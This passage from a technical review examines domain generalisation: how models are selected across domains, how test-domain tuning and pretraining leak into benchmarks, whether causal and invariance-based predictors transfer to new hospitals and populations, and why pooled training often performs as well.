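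Other selection rules had little room to improve on pooled validation. On VLCS and Office-Home, where Zaveri had tested every candidate, pooled validation selected settings that were on average 0.94 points worse than the best of the 64. Selecting by mean accuracy on left-out domains fell short of the best by 2.06 points, and selecting by the mean minus the standard deviation, without a shortlist, fell short by 1.16. The best measured candidate probably benefited from luck, so even a perfect rule might have gained less than a point over pooled validation.

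**Shifts between the training domains may not resemble the shift to the new one.** Performance on left-out domains estimates performance on new ones if all the domains are random draws from the same distribution, but researchers deliberately chose the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. Settings that help a network move from photographs to paintings may not help with sketches, which lack colour and most texture. The value of leaving out whole domains also seems to depend on the dataset. On Office-Home, the rank correlation between candidates' validation scores and their test accuracy was 0.98 when scores were averaged over left-out domains and 0.94 with pooled validation. On VLCS, it was 0.67 with left-out domains and 0.81 with pooled validation.

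Zaveri later compared nine variants of the new rule with pooled validation on all four datasets. The best variant gained 0.09 points on average and the worst lost 0.47. Choosing a variant by its results on three datasets and applying it to the fourth lost 0.43 points on average, so there was no sign of a rule that would transfer to a new benchmark.

### Leaks in the benchmarks

Comparisons between selection rules are informative only if the test domain is really new, but some recent papers still use the test domain to select models. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) does this throughout, while *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does it for Colored MNIST but uses pooled validation for Office-Home. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its settings on the test dataset, then checked that its method kept its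 lead when validation used only data derived from the training domain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the evaluation of domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers who repeatedly test on the same "unseen" domain are using information about it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, propose testing each trained model on several new domains at once, because it is harder to tune one combination of settings to all of them. They measured how much better models scored when selected on the test domains instead of by pooled validation. On three domains of NICO++, a dataset of photographs with different backgrounds, this gain fell from 1.26 points with one test domain to 0.72 with three. On the other three domains, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

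A second leak comes from pretraining. Most methods start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network on the benchmark with training only its last layer, which relies more on the pretraining. On Office-Home, training only the last layer was more accurate, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, the two did equally well when the new domain was photographs, but training only the last layer was 31 points worse on sketches. Success on new photographs therefore seems to come largely from ImageNet pretraining. When the network was instead pretrained without labels, training the whole network was 14 points better on Office-Home.

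This leak can change how methods rank. When Yu and colleagues switched to pretraining without labels and used more than one test domain where the dataset allowed it, RSC rose from seventh to second of ten methods, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which looks for solutions that small changes in the network's weights barely affect, stayed first. Pretraining presumably distorts leave-one-domain-out validation too, because a network that has learned from ImageNet has already seen photographs, even if they are left out of the training domains.

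Larger pretraining datasets make it harder to find a domain that a model has not already seen. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained versions of CLIP, a network that learns from web images and their captions, on only natural photographs or only artistic renditions. These versions generalised to other domains only about as well as networks trained on ImageNet. Much of the original CLIP's apparent ability to generalise therefore came from having seen those domains in training. Since retraining CLIP without certain domains is very expensive, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead tries to make the trained model unlearn them before testing.

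### Selecting by something other than accuracy

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the mismatch between validation and test accuracy to misleading correlations that are also present in the validation data. More validation data of the same kind would not help. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tries reserving one environment for model selection only. In some of its experiments, the misleading correlation in that environment has a strength between those in the training and test environments. Designing such an environment requires knowing which correlation will change.

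Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, select models by a test of causal structure instead of by accuracy. Their network learns two representations of each image, one meant to contain the causes of the label and the other its effects. If the assumed causal graph is right, the two representations are independent once the label and the domain are known. Salaudeen and Koyejo therefore choose the settings that bring the representations closest to this independence on held-out data from the training domains.

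| Method and selection rule | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, pooled validation | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| TCRI, lowest dependence | 54.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% |
| TCRI, selection on test domain | 68.2% | 67.7% | 56.4% |

On Colored MNIST, this raised the lowest accuracy on a test domain from 10% to 53%, but lowered accuracy on the other two by 17 and 13 points. Even 53% is only slightly better than guessing, which would give about 50% in all three domains, and a network that used shape would reach 75%. The comparison changes both the training method and the selection rule, so it does not isolate the effect of selection. The last row of the table shows that the same training method could produce better networks in all three domains, but the dependence score did not select them.

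## Do causal and invariance-based predictors transfer better to new hospitals and populations?

Hospital records and surveys contain familiar inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so researchers can use subject knowledge to choose the ones that cause the outcome. In the largest test of this approach, predictors limited to causes did worse in new populations than predictors that used every available input. Anchor regression keeps all the inputs but penalises average errors that differ between environments. It has produced small gains in intensive care, mainly for hospitals unlike those in the training data.

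Some medical researchers already choose inputs by their causal role. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two versions of this strategy. Piccininni (2020) keeps only the causes of the outcome. Lemmon and colleagues also keep its effects, using either all direct causes and effects or the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of inputs whose values, once known, make all other inputs uninformative about the outcome. These researchers hope that a model with fewer inputs will contain fewer whose relation to the outcome varies between hospitals.

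### Causal features in sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the strategy on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models on one population and tested them on another that lived in a different region or differed in a personal characteristic such as education or weight.

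They sorted the inputs of each task, which they call features, with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the outcome but may be affected by it, and features with a plausible but uncertain effect.
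- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

For predicting a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The table shows the number of features in six of the tasks.

| Outcome | New population | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
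|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income level | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The American South | 54 | 36 | 8 | None |
| Diabetes | People of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | Patients with Medicare insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

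For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out people from the training population (pooled validation).

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training population and the new one, to within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than models with only the causal ones in every task. Models with only the causal features often learned very little, and in seven tasks they predicted the more common label for nearly everyone.

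In seven tasks, models using all the features also lost significantly less accuracy than causal models when moved to the new population. Causal models lost less only when predicting death in hospital, where the model predicted survival for everyone.

The gap in accuracy between feature sets varied widely by task. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% for the weakest predictor to roughly 80% with all the features. For diabetes, every feature set was about 83% accurate in the new population, the same as predicting that nobody had diabetes. Even the best model's balanced accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the diabetes task provides little evidence about which features transfer.

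Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training population, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new population. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks. This is evidence against keeping only causal features, but not against Lemmon and colleagues' broader selection.

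Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets did significantly better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers an online exercise correctly. There, leaving out the skill that the exercise tests improved accuracy in new schools. But that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception isn't evidence for causal predictors.

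### Invariance methods on the same data

Nastl and Hardt also tested five training methods, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, that look for invariance in the data instead of relying on expert judgement. These methods need at least two training environments with enough data, which only eight of the tasks provide. None of the methods improved on an ordinary model with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy was often indistinguishable from that of a model using one of the two causal sets.

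Invariant causal prediction, which tests subsets of inputs for invariance, was practical for six tasks. In four of them, no subset passed. For voting, the method found no causes. For unemployment, it identified two, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt regard having worked as an effect of employment status, so the method's only positive result was at least partly wrong.

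Some relations in the data may still be stable enough to use despite these rejections. The test for income used about 121,000 people, enough to detect differences too small to matter for prediction. Regions can also affect incomes directly, for example through local wages, and then no subset of inputs is likely to be invariant.

### How far the negative result extends

Choosing settings by accuracy in the training population probably made little difference to the comparison of feature sets. The choice was only among models with the same features, and different settings could hardly make age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight enough to predict which intensive-care patients will die. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of whether causal predictors transfer better, and it also did no better than using all the features.

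The choice of settings matters more for the invariance methods. The search covered penalties from 0.1 to 100,000 for invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation. A strong penalty usually lowers accuracy in the training population, so the rule tends to select penalties too weak to have much effect. The same methods might have done better with leave-one-environment-out validation. The evidence against them is therefore weaker than that against causal feature sets, and it also comes from half as many tasks.

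The theory also guarantees only a low worst-case risk over very large changes to the inputs, and only if the data include all the causes. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in one naturally occurring new population per task, and they present their result as evidence that such data rarely meet the theory's assumptions. In a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues point out that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relation to the outcome.

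Nastl and Hardt name two hospital problems where causal reasoning might still help. In the first, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for them to stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would classify them as safe to stay at home, where they would not get the treatment they depended on.

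The second problem arose when a Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008. Models trained on raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 became clearly less accurate after the change. Models remained surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The grouping may have helped more by making measurements consistent than by identifying causes, because the grouped variables can also be effects of the illness.

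### Anchor boosting in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues used records from the same Boston hospital, before and after the change of system, as two of nine intensive-care databases. The nine contain about 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China, and differ in equipment, treatment policies, the patients they include and how often staff measured each variable. According to Londschien and colleagues, an earlier study of multi-hospital training, by Rockenschaub and colleagues in 2024, found that many domain generalisation methods improved little on simple baselines.

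The four tasks were to predict a patient's creatinine level 24 hours ahead, lactate level four hours ahead, acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within eight hours. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Each model had 100 to 200 inputs that summarised the patient's recent history, such as the average, highest value and trend of each measurement.

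Anchor boosting, their tree-based version of anchor regression, works as follows for a numerical outcome.

1. Start by predicting the overall average for everyone.
2. For each record $i$ in database $e$, calculate the residual $r_i$ (the outcome minus the current prediction) and the database's mean residual $\bar r_e$. Set the target for the next tree to

$$t_i=r_i+(\gamma-1)\,\bar r_e.$$

3. Fit a small tree that predicts these targets from the inputs.
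4. Keep the tree's branches, but choose the values at their ends to minimise the anchor regression objective.
5. Add one tenth of the tree's output to the current prediction and return to step 2, until there are 1,000 trees.

With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary boosting on the pooled data. If $\gamma=4$ and the current predictions for a database are 0.5 too low on average, a patient in that database whose prediction is 0.2 too low has a target of $0.2+3\times0.5=1.7$ instead of 0.2. The next tree therefore mainly fits the database's average error.

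Step 4 must set all the end values together, because changing one alters the mean residual of every database with records there. When Londschien and colleagues used a simpler update, the algorithm did not converge at large penalties ($\gamma\ge50$), even with very small step sizes.

They divided the databases into two groups before testing. Six "core" databases came from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. To test on one of these, they trained on the other five. The remaining three databases covered a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a children's hospital in China, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. They expected these three to differ most and never trained on them in the main tests. To test on these, they trained on all six core databases.

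Anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error for creatinine by about 1% on four of the databases (a collection from 207 American hospitals, the older Boston records, a Swiss hospital and the Chicago group) and by about 3% on the children's hospital database. Linear anchor regression reduced it by about 1% to 3% on the Austrian database and the two Chinese ones. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty tended to help on some databases but not all.

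The method also improved predictions of acute kidney injury. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, rose by about 1% on some databases and 4% on data from the children's hospital. This measure depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so adding a constant to every prediction could not have produced the gain.

### What a 1% improvement is worth

To judge whether such small percentages matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model of its own. They trained models on random groups of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the new database, with 20 draws at each size, and noted the group size at which the typical error matched that of the model from elsewhere.

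On several databases, the best penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed. This happened with anchor boosting on the older Boston records, and with linear anchor regression on the 207 American hospitals, the Austrian database and the Chinese infection patients. Error falls slowly as the number of patients grows, so even a 1% reduction in error can be equivalent to adding many patients.

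By contrast, the children's hospital had the largest reduction, at 3%, but a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could match the external model. Adult data were so uninformative about children that even a large relative improvement made the external model only as good as one trained on that small local sample.

These comparisons seem to show the best gain over a range of penalties, and picking the best penalty requires outcome data from the new hospital. A hospital without such data would have to choose the penalty another way and would probably gain less.

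### Why validation chose too small a penalty

Londschien and colleagues used leave-one-environment-out validation on the core databases to choose the $\gamma$ with the lowest average error. The chosen $\gamma$ was usually between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for another core database but too small for the three most dissimilar databases.

The reason is that the core databases are fairly similar to one another. In the linear theory, $\gamma$ protects against shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in training. Suppose that a left-out core database differs from the others by 1.5 times the typical training shift, and the children's hospital differs by five times that shift. The best values of $\gamma$ would then be about $1.5^2=2.25$ and $5^2=25$. Validation on core databases would find a value near 2.25, because none of them differs from the others as much as the children's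 hospital does.

Selecting $\gamma$ by the worst left-out database instead of the average would not reliably solve this. Some outcomes are harder to predict in one hospital than in another, and these differences in error were much larger than the gains from the penalty. The worst database may therefore be the noisiest rather than the one with the largest shift.

Prior knowledge of how different the new hospital is is not enough to set $\gamma$, because in the linear models the best $\gamma$ also depended on the ordinary penalty for large coefficients. Making that penalty ten times stronger made the best $\gamma$ about ten times smaller.

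### Patients as environments

In most of the tests the environment was the database. Londschien and colleagues also tried three other anchors:

- the database combined with the type of admission, insurance, ward and year;
- the patient's diagnosis codes;
- the patient's identity.

When patient identity is the anchor, the method penalises each patient's average error and so treats each patient as an environment, as in the EEG studies. The core training data contain about 300,000 patients but only six databases.

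When predicting lactate, linear anchor regression could reduce the error on the Austrian database, the Chicago group and the children's hospital with any of the four anchors. Boosting showed a similar but noisier pattern. Differences between patients therefore seem to provide some of the same protection as differences between hospitals. That would help a hospital with data from only one site, although the models in this experiment were always trained on data from several.

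Patient identity has a statistical drawback because the data from the 207 American hospitals contain fewer than three lactate records per patient on average. A patient's mean error is therefore a very noisy estimate of any lasting difference between that patient and others.

The result for diagnosis codes was more surprising. The theory requires anchors that nothing else in the system influences, but staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the course of the illness can affect them. The method still helped, which suggests that it tolerates some violations of this assumption.

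### Three regimes of local data

A new hospital can often provide at least a few patients with known outcomes. Londschien and colleagues therefore compared three options as the number of local patients grew: using the external model unchanged, refitting it to local data, and training a local model from scratch. To refit a boosted model, they kept the branches of every tree and moved the values at their ends part of the way towards values estimated from local patients. They chose how far to move them by cross-validation on the local patients.

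They found three regimes:

1. **Very few local patients.** The external model is best left unchanged, because refitting adds more noise than information.
2. **A moderate number.** Refitting the external model gives the lowest error.
3. **Many local patients.** A model trained only on local data is best, and the external data have no further value.

The boundaries depended on the task and the hospital. For five of the six core databases, the external model did as well as a model trained on about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and external data stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The external model was equivalent to fewer local patients for the Austrian database and the three most dissimilar ones, and to only about 100 for predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital.

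Another way to improve the external model is to train it on more data. Londschien and colleagues cite Burger and colleagues (2025), who trained a large general-purpose model on intensive-care records. At new hospitals, this model also performed as well as one trained on several thousand local patients. Quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data. If the same relation held for anchor regression, its best gains would be about as large as those from quadrupling the external data.

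### Kidney failure across American states

A much smaller study reports larger gains. Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, used health records from All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. They predicted which patients with already poor kidney function would be diagnosed with end-stage kidney failure. They treated each state as an environment, training on Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and New York and testing on Illinois and Texas.

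Their method, FILM, is a logistic regression that gives every input $j$ a coefficient $b_j$ and a switch $a_j$ between 0 and 1. The model uses their product, so an input with $a_j=0$ has no effect. The penalty for instability is

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\sum_j a_j^2\,(g_j^e)^2,\qquad g_j^e=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i x_{ij}^e\,(\hat p_i^e-y_i^e),$$

where $\hat p_i^e$ is the predicted probability of kidney failure for patient $i$ in state $e$ and $y_i^e$ is 1 if it occurred. The quantity $g_j^e$ is zero when a small change to the coefficient of input $j$ would not improve the fit in that state. An input therefore escapes the penalty if the same coefficient suits every state or if its switch is at 0. Because the switches can take intermediate values, the method avoids a search through all $2^{51}$ subsets of the 51 inputs.

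The table shows the AUC in the two new states. Robust FILM replaces averages over states with medians, so one faulty state has less influence. CoCo is an earlier invariance method that works best when the analyst already knows some of the invariant inputs. For the last two rows, Knight and colleagues added data from California to the training set after reversing each patient's outcome with probability one half.

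| Training data | Test state | Pooled logistic regression | FILM | Robust FILM | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | Illinois | 0.779 | 0.837 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| Three states | Texas | 0.691 | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.479 |
| With corrupted California data | Illinois | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.759 | 0.340 |
| With corrupted California data | Texas | 0.513 | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.465 |

FILM kept five inputs: creatinine, kidney disease due to type 1 diabetes, a form of anaemia, bacteria in the blood, and systemic sclerosis (a connective tissue disease). All five have known links to kidney failure.

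However, only 43 people in the training data developed kidney failure, along with 16 in the Texas data and 41 in the Illinois data. By a standard approximation, each AUC for Texas has a standard error of about 0.07, almost as large as the 0.09 difference between FILM and pooled regression. For Illinois, the standard error is about 0.04 and the difference is 0.06. The two comparisons agree, but they are not independent because they rely on the same 43 training cases.

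The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of invariance. The pooled model's penalty shrinks coefficients but normally keeps all 51 inputs, which is a lot for 43 cases. A pooled model with only five inputs might have transferred better too. Some of FILM's gain may also have come from validation on a separate state, because Knight and colleagues chose its settings by its performance on Massachusetts, which they left out of the fitting. CoCo, which also looks for invariant effects, did worse than pooled regression in every row.

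### Comparing the studies

| Study | New population | Method | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | Another region, school or social group | Inputs that experts consider causal | All inputs | Accuracy | No gain in any of 16 tasks, often a large loss |
| Nastl and Hardt | The same, in eight tasks | Five invariance methods | Ordinary models with arguably causal inputs | Accuracy | No gain |
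| Londschien and colleagues | Other intensive-care databases | Anchor boosting | Ordinary boosting with the same inputs | Squared error for creatinine | About 1% lower on four databases, 3% on a children's hospital |
| Knight and colleagues | Two other states | FILM | Pooled logistic regression | AUC | 0.06 and 0.09 higher |

The first and third rows are compatible because the methods treat unstable inputs differently. Causal selection drops an unstable input entirely, losing any predictive value it has in the new population. Anchor regression keeps the input and reduces its weight only as much as the training environments justify.

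Accuracy is less sensitive than squared error because it changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between two classes. A 1% reduction in squared error might not affect it. Nastl and Hardt could therefore have missed gains as small as those in intensive care, but not gains as large as the losses they found for some causal feature sets.

None of the three studies compared how pooled and leave-one-environment-out validation of the same candidates affected results on new hospitals or populations. Londschien and colleagues come closest, since their candidates differed mainly in the penalty and included ordinary boosting. They found that leaving out whole databases was a poor way to choose the best candidate for the most dissimilar hospitals.

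The sizes of the gains reported across these studies may be misleading. The largest gain comes from the study with the fewest patients and the weakest baseline. The intensive-care gains are more credible because the baseline used the same inputs and kind of model. However, the largest of these in percentage terms was at a hospital that could have matched the external model using data from fewer than 100 of its own patients.

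## Why does training on all pooled features so often do as well or better?

Pooled training on every input has matched or beaten causal and invariance-based methods in most comparisons on real data, even though it uses inputs whose relation to the outcome can change. This may be because the data leave out some of the causes, so other inputs have to stand in for them. Most shifts may also be too mild to make unstable inputs harmful. Alternatively, harmful shifts may be common in practice but missing from the benchmarks or hidden in their averages.

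### Proxies for missing causes

The guarantee for causal predictors requires data on all the causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, examine what happens when one is missing. In their example, a hidden cause $C_1$ and an observed cause $C_2$ both affect the outcome. They also affect a further input $X$, which has no effect on the outcome:

$$Y := C_1+C_2+N_Y,\qquad X := C_1-C_2+N_X.$$

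The two causes and two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In a hospital, $C_1$ might be an infection that nobody measures directly, and $X$ a laboratory test that responds to it.

The best predictor from the observed cause alone is $C_2$, with a mean squared error of 2. Since $X+C_2=C_1+N_X$, adding the two inputs gives a noisy measurement of the hidden cause $C_1$. The best predictor from both inputs is $C_2+\tfrac12(X+C_2)$, with an error of 1.5. The table shows what happens if we keep both predictors fixed and change one variable at a time.

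| Change in the new environment | Error using $C_2$ alone | Error using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the hidden cause $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra variance of 4 in the observed cause $C_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 1 in the proxy $X$ | 2 | 1.75 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in the proxy $X$ | 2 | 2.5 |

The proxy $X$ helps after a change in either cause. It hurts only when the extra noise in $X$ has a variance above 2, for instance because the new hospital uses a less precise laboratory test. The large shift in the hidden cause breaks the invariant relation between $C_2$ and $Y$, but it hurts the causal predictor more than the predictor that uses $X$.

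The rating in the reaction-time example works similarly, because the noise $N_Y$ stands for everything unmeasured that affects the reaction time. Zuo and Wang add that if the data included all the causes, the other inputs would carry no further information, and pooled regression alone would find the causal predictor. That is true only if none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome, and the rating is such an effect.

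Causal inputs did worse than all inputs in the 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt, plausibly because the causal inputs left out some causes. For example, the five causal inputs for predicting death in hospital clearly leave out many of its causes.

### Choosing inputs from unlabelled data

Extra noise in $X$ is also visible from the inputs alone, because it makes $X$ vary more and weakens its correlation with $C_2$. Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), uses such changes to choose inputs for a new environment without any outcomes from it.

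1. For each candidate subset of the inputs, fit a regression to the pooled training data.
2. For each training environment, find the subset with the lowest error there, and summarise the environment's inputs by statistics such as means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Train a classifier to predict the best subset from the summary.
4. In the new environment, calculate the summary from the unlabelled inputs and use the regression for the predicted subset.

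When there are too many subsets to list, a second version gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, which a neural network calculates from the environment's inputs.

Zuo and Wang simulated the example above with 100 training environments for each of the three kinds of change and 100 records per environment. The method chose the best subset in 97.0% of new environments, and in 90.5% with five training environments of each kind.

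The range of noise levels in training mattered more. The extra noise had a standard deviation of up to 4 in new environments. When it reached only 1.2 in training, the method chose correctly 79.4% of the time. A rule that always used the proxy would be right about 78% of the time if the noise levels were evenly spread. The proxy becomes harmful only at a standard deviation of about 1.4, so these training environments included almost no examples in which leaving it out was better.

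Unlabelled data are not always enough to tell which change has occurred. If the variance of the hidden cause rises from 1 to 5, the variance of $X$ rises to 7 and its covariance with $C_2$ stays at −1. Adding noise of variance 4 to $X$ instead gives the same variance and covariance. If the variables are normal, the inputs then have the same distribution in both cases. The error with the proxy is 2.5 either way, but the error without it is 6 if the hidden cause changed and 2 if the noise changed, so the proxy should be used only in the first case. No method that uses only the inputs can choose correctly in both cases. Zuo and Wang acknowledge this limit.

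They also tested EACS on two real datasets. The first contains 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They treated each of its 731 days as an environment and used temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed as inputs. EACS had a lower average squared error than the Lasso, anchor regression and a regression on any fixed subset of the inputs. Invariant causal prediction, which found no invariant relation across days and predicted the same average for every hour, did worst.

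The second task was to predict the logarithm of people's income from census data. The environments were the 50 American states and Puerto Rico, each with about 32,000 people. EACS again had the lowest average error, but it was only modestly lower than that of the strongest alternatives.

These results suggest that the best inputs for a day or a state are partly predictable from its unlabelled data. They are weaker evidence that hidden causes are the reason. The competing methods all used one linear formula for every day, whereas EACS lets the formula depend on that day's overall weather, which could improve predictions even if the data included every cause. EACS also needs a batch of inputs from the new environment. In the bicycle test, it used the full day's weather to predict each hour, so it could not have made these predictions in the morning.

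An earlier method, from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), has a similar aim. It uses predictions from stable inputs in place of labels to learn how to use the unstable inputs in the new environment.

### Accuracy on the line

Unstable inputs also do little harm if their relation to the outcome changes only slightly. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models' accuracy on held-out data from the training environment with their accuracy in a new one. Models that did better in the first often did better in the second, and the plotted results lay close to a line. The researchers called this pattern "accuracy on the line". It was strong for photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera images, and weaker for tissue slides from new hospitals.

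Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the pattern as a condition on every model $f$:

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon .$$

$A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies in the two environments, $a$ sets the slope of the line and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2.

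If the line rises and the models lie close to it, the model with the best pooled validation score is also close to the best in the new environment. Leaving out whole environments to choose a model then helps little. This may be why the two selection rules did about equally well on most image benchmarks.

A small example shows how large a shift can be before the unstable input does harm. Let the label be 1 or −1 equally often. A stable input equals the label plus normal noise of variance 1, and an unstable input equals $s$ times the label plus independent noise of the same variance. A classifier adds $b$ times the unstable input to the stable one and goes by the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

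$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+bs}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right).$$

In training $s=1$, so the best weight is $b=1$.

| $s$ in the new environment | Accuracy with both inputs | Accuracy with the stable input alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

As long as $s$ stays above 0.41, the classifier that is better in training is also better in the new environment.

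But the line can rise even when the shift makes unstable inputs harmful, because models also differ in general quality. If $s$ drops to 0, for example, the unstable input lowers the accuracy of the classifier that uses both inputs by 8 points in the new environment. That classifier is still better in both environments than a poor one that is right 62% of the time in each, so a plot of the two would slope upwards.

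Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, also found several datasets where the line slopes downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when there are also nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the outcome.

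To fit a wrong label, a model has to distinguish the mislabelled record from similar ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so. In the example above, if these features add a variance of 0.01 to the score of the classifier with the stable input, its training accuracy falls from 84.1% to 84.0%. If their standard deviation is ten times as large in the new environment, they add a variance of 1 there, and accuracy drops to 76.0%. The line slopes downwards if models that fit the training data more closely gain a little in the old environment and lose a lot in the new one.

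Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier in the new environment and showed the reversal on synthetic and real data. Training on more data did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) found that label noise makes pooled training rely more on misleading correlations, which should favour methods that discourage the use of unstable inputs. Domain generalisation methods did resist this effect in synthetic experiments, but they did not reliably outperform pooled training on real benchmarks.

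### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that pooled training looks robust because most benchmarks do not test the problem that invariance is meant to solve. They call a benchmark misspecified if its new environments contain no shift that worsens the predictions of a model that uses unstable correlations.

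An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives the condition for a useful test. In the new environment, the correlation between the non-causal inputs and the label must either reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. In the example above, $s$ must fall below 0.41. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Their result presumably assumes that the models differ mainly in how they use unstable inputs, because the comparison with the poor classifier gives a rising line even at $s=0$.

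Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. If a second hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, the tube is just as informative there, and a model that relies on it would score well in a test at that hospital. The model would still miss collapsed lungs in the patients who need it, those who have not yet been diagnosed.

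The researchers examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Most displayed accuracy on the line and so failed the test. Colored MNIST passes by design, because the relation between colour and label reverses in one domain. They also found harmful correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset for recognising toxic online comments. They suggest looking for more datasets around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

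*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of existing benchmarks. In a satellite-image dataset from WILDS, for example, the test images were taken several years after the training images, but the misleading correlations do not reverse. The paper also describes Colored MNIST as too simple to represent real backgrounds. *OoD Bench* (2022) divides benchmarks into those where the new environment mainly contains new kinds of input and those where it mainly changes correlations. Methods that did well on one group had weaknesses on the other, so averaging over both can hide a real advantage on one.

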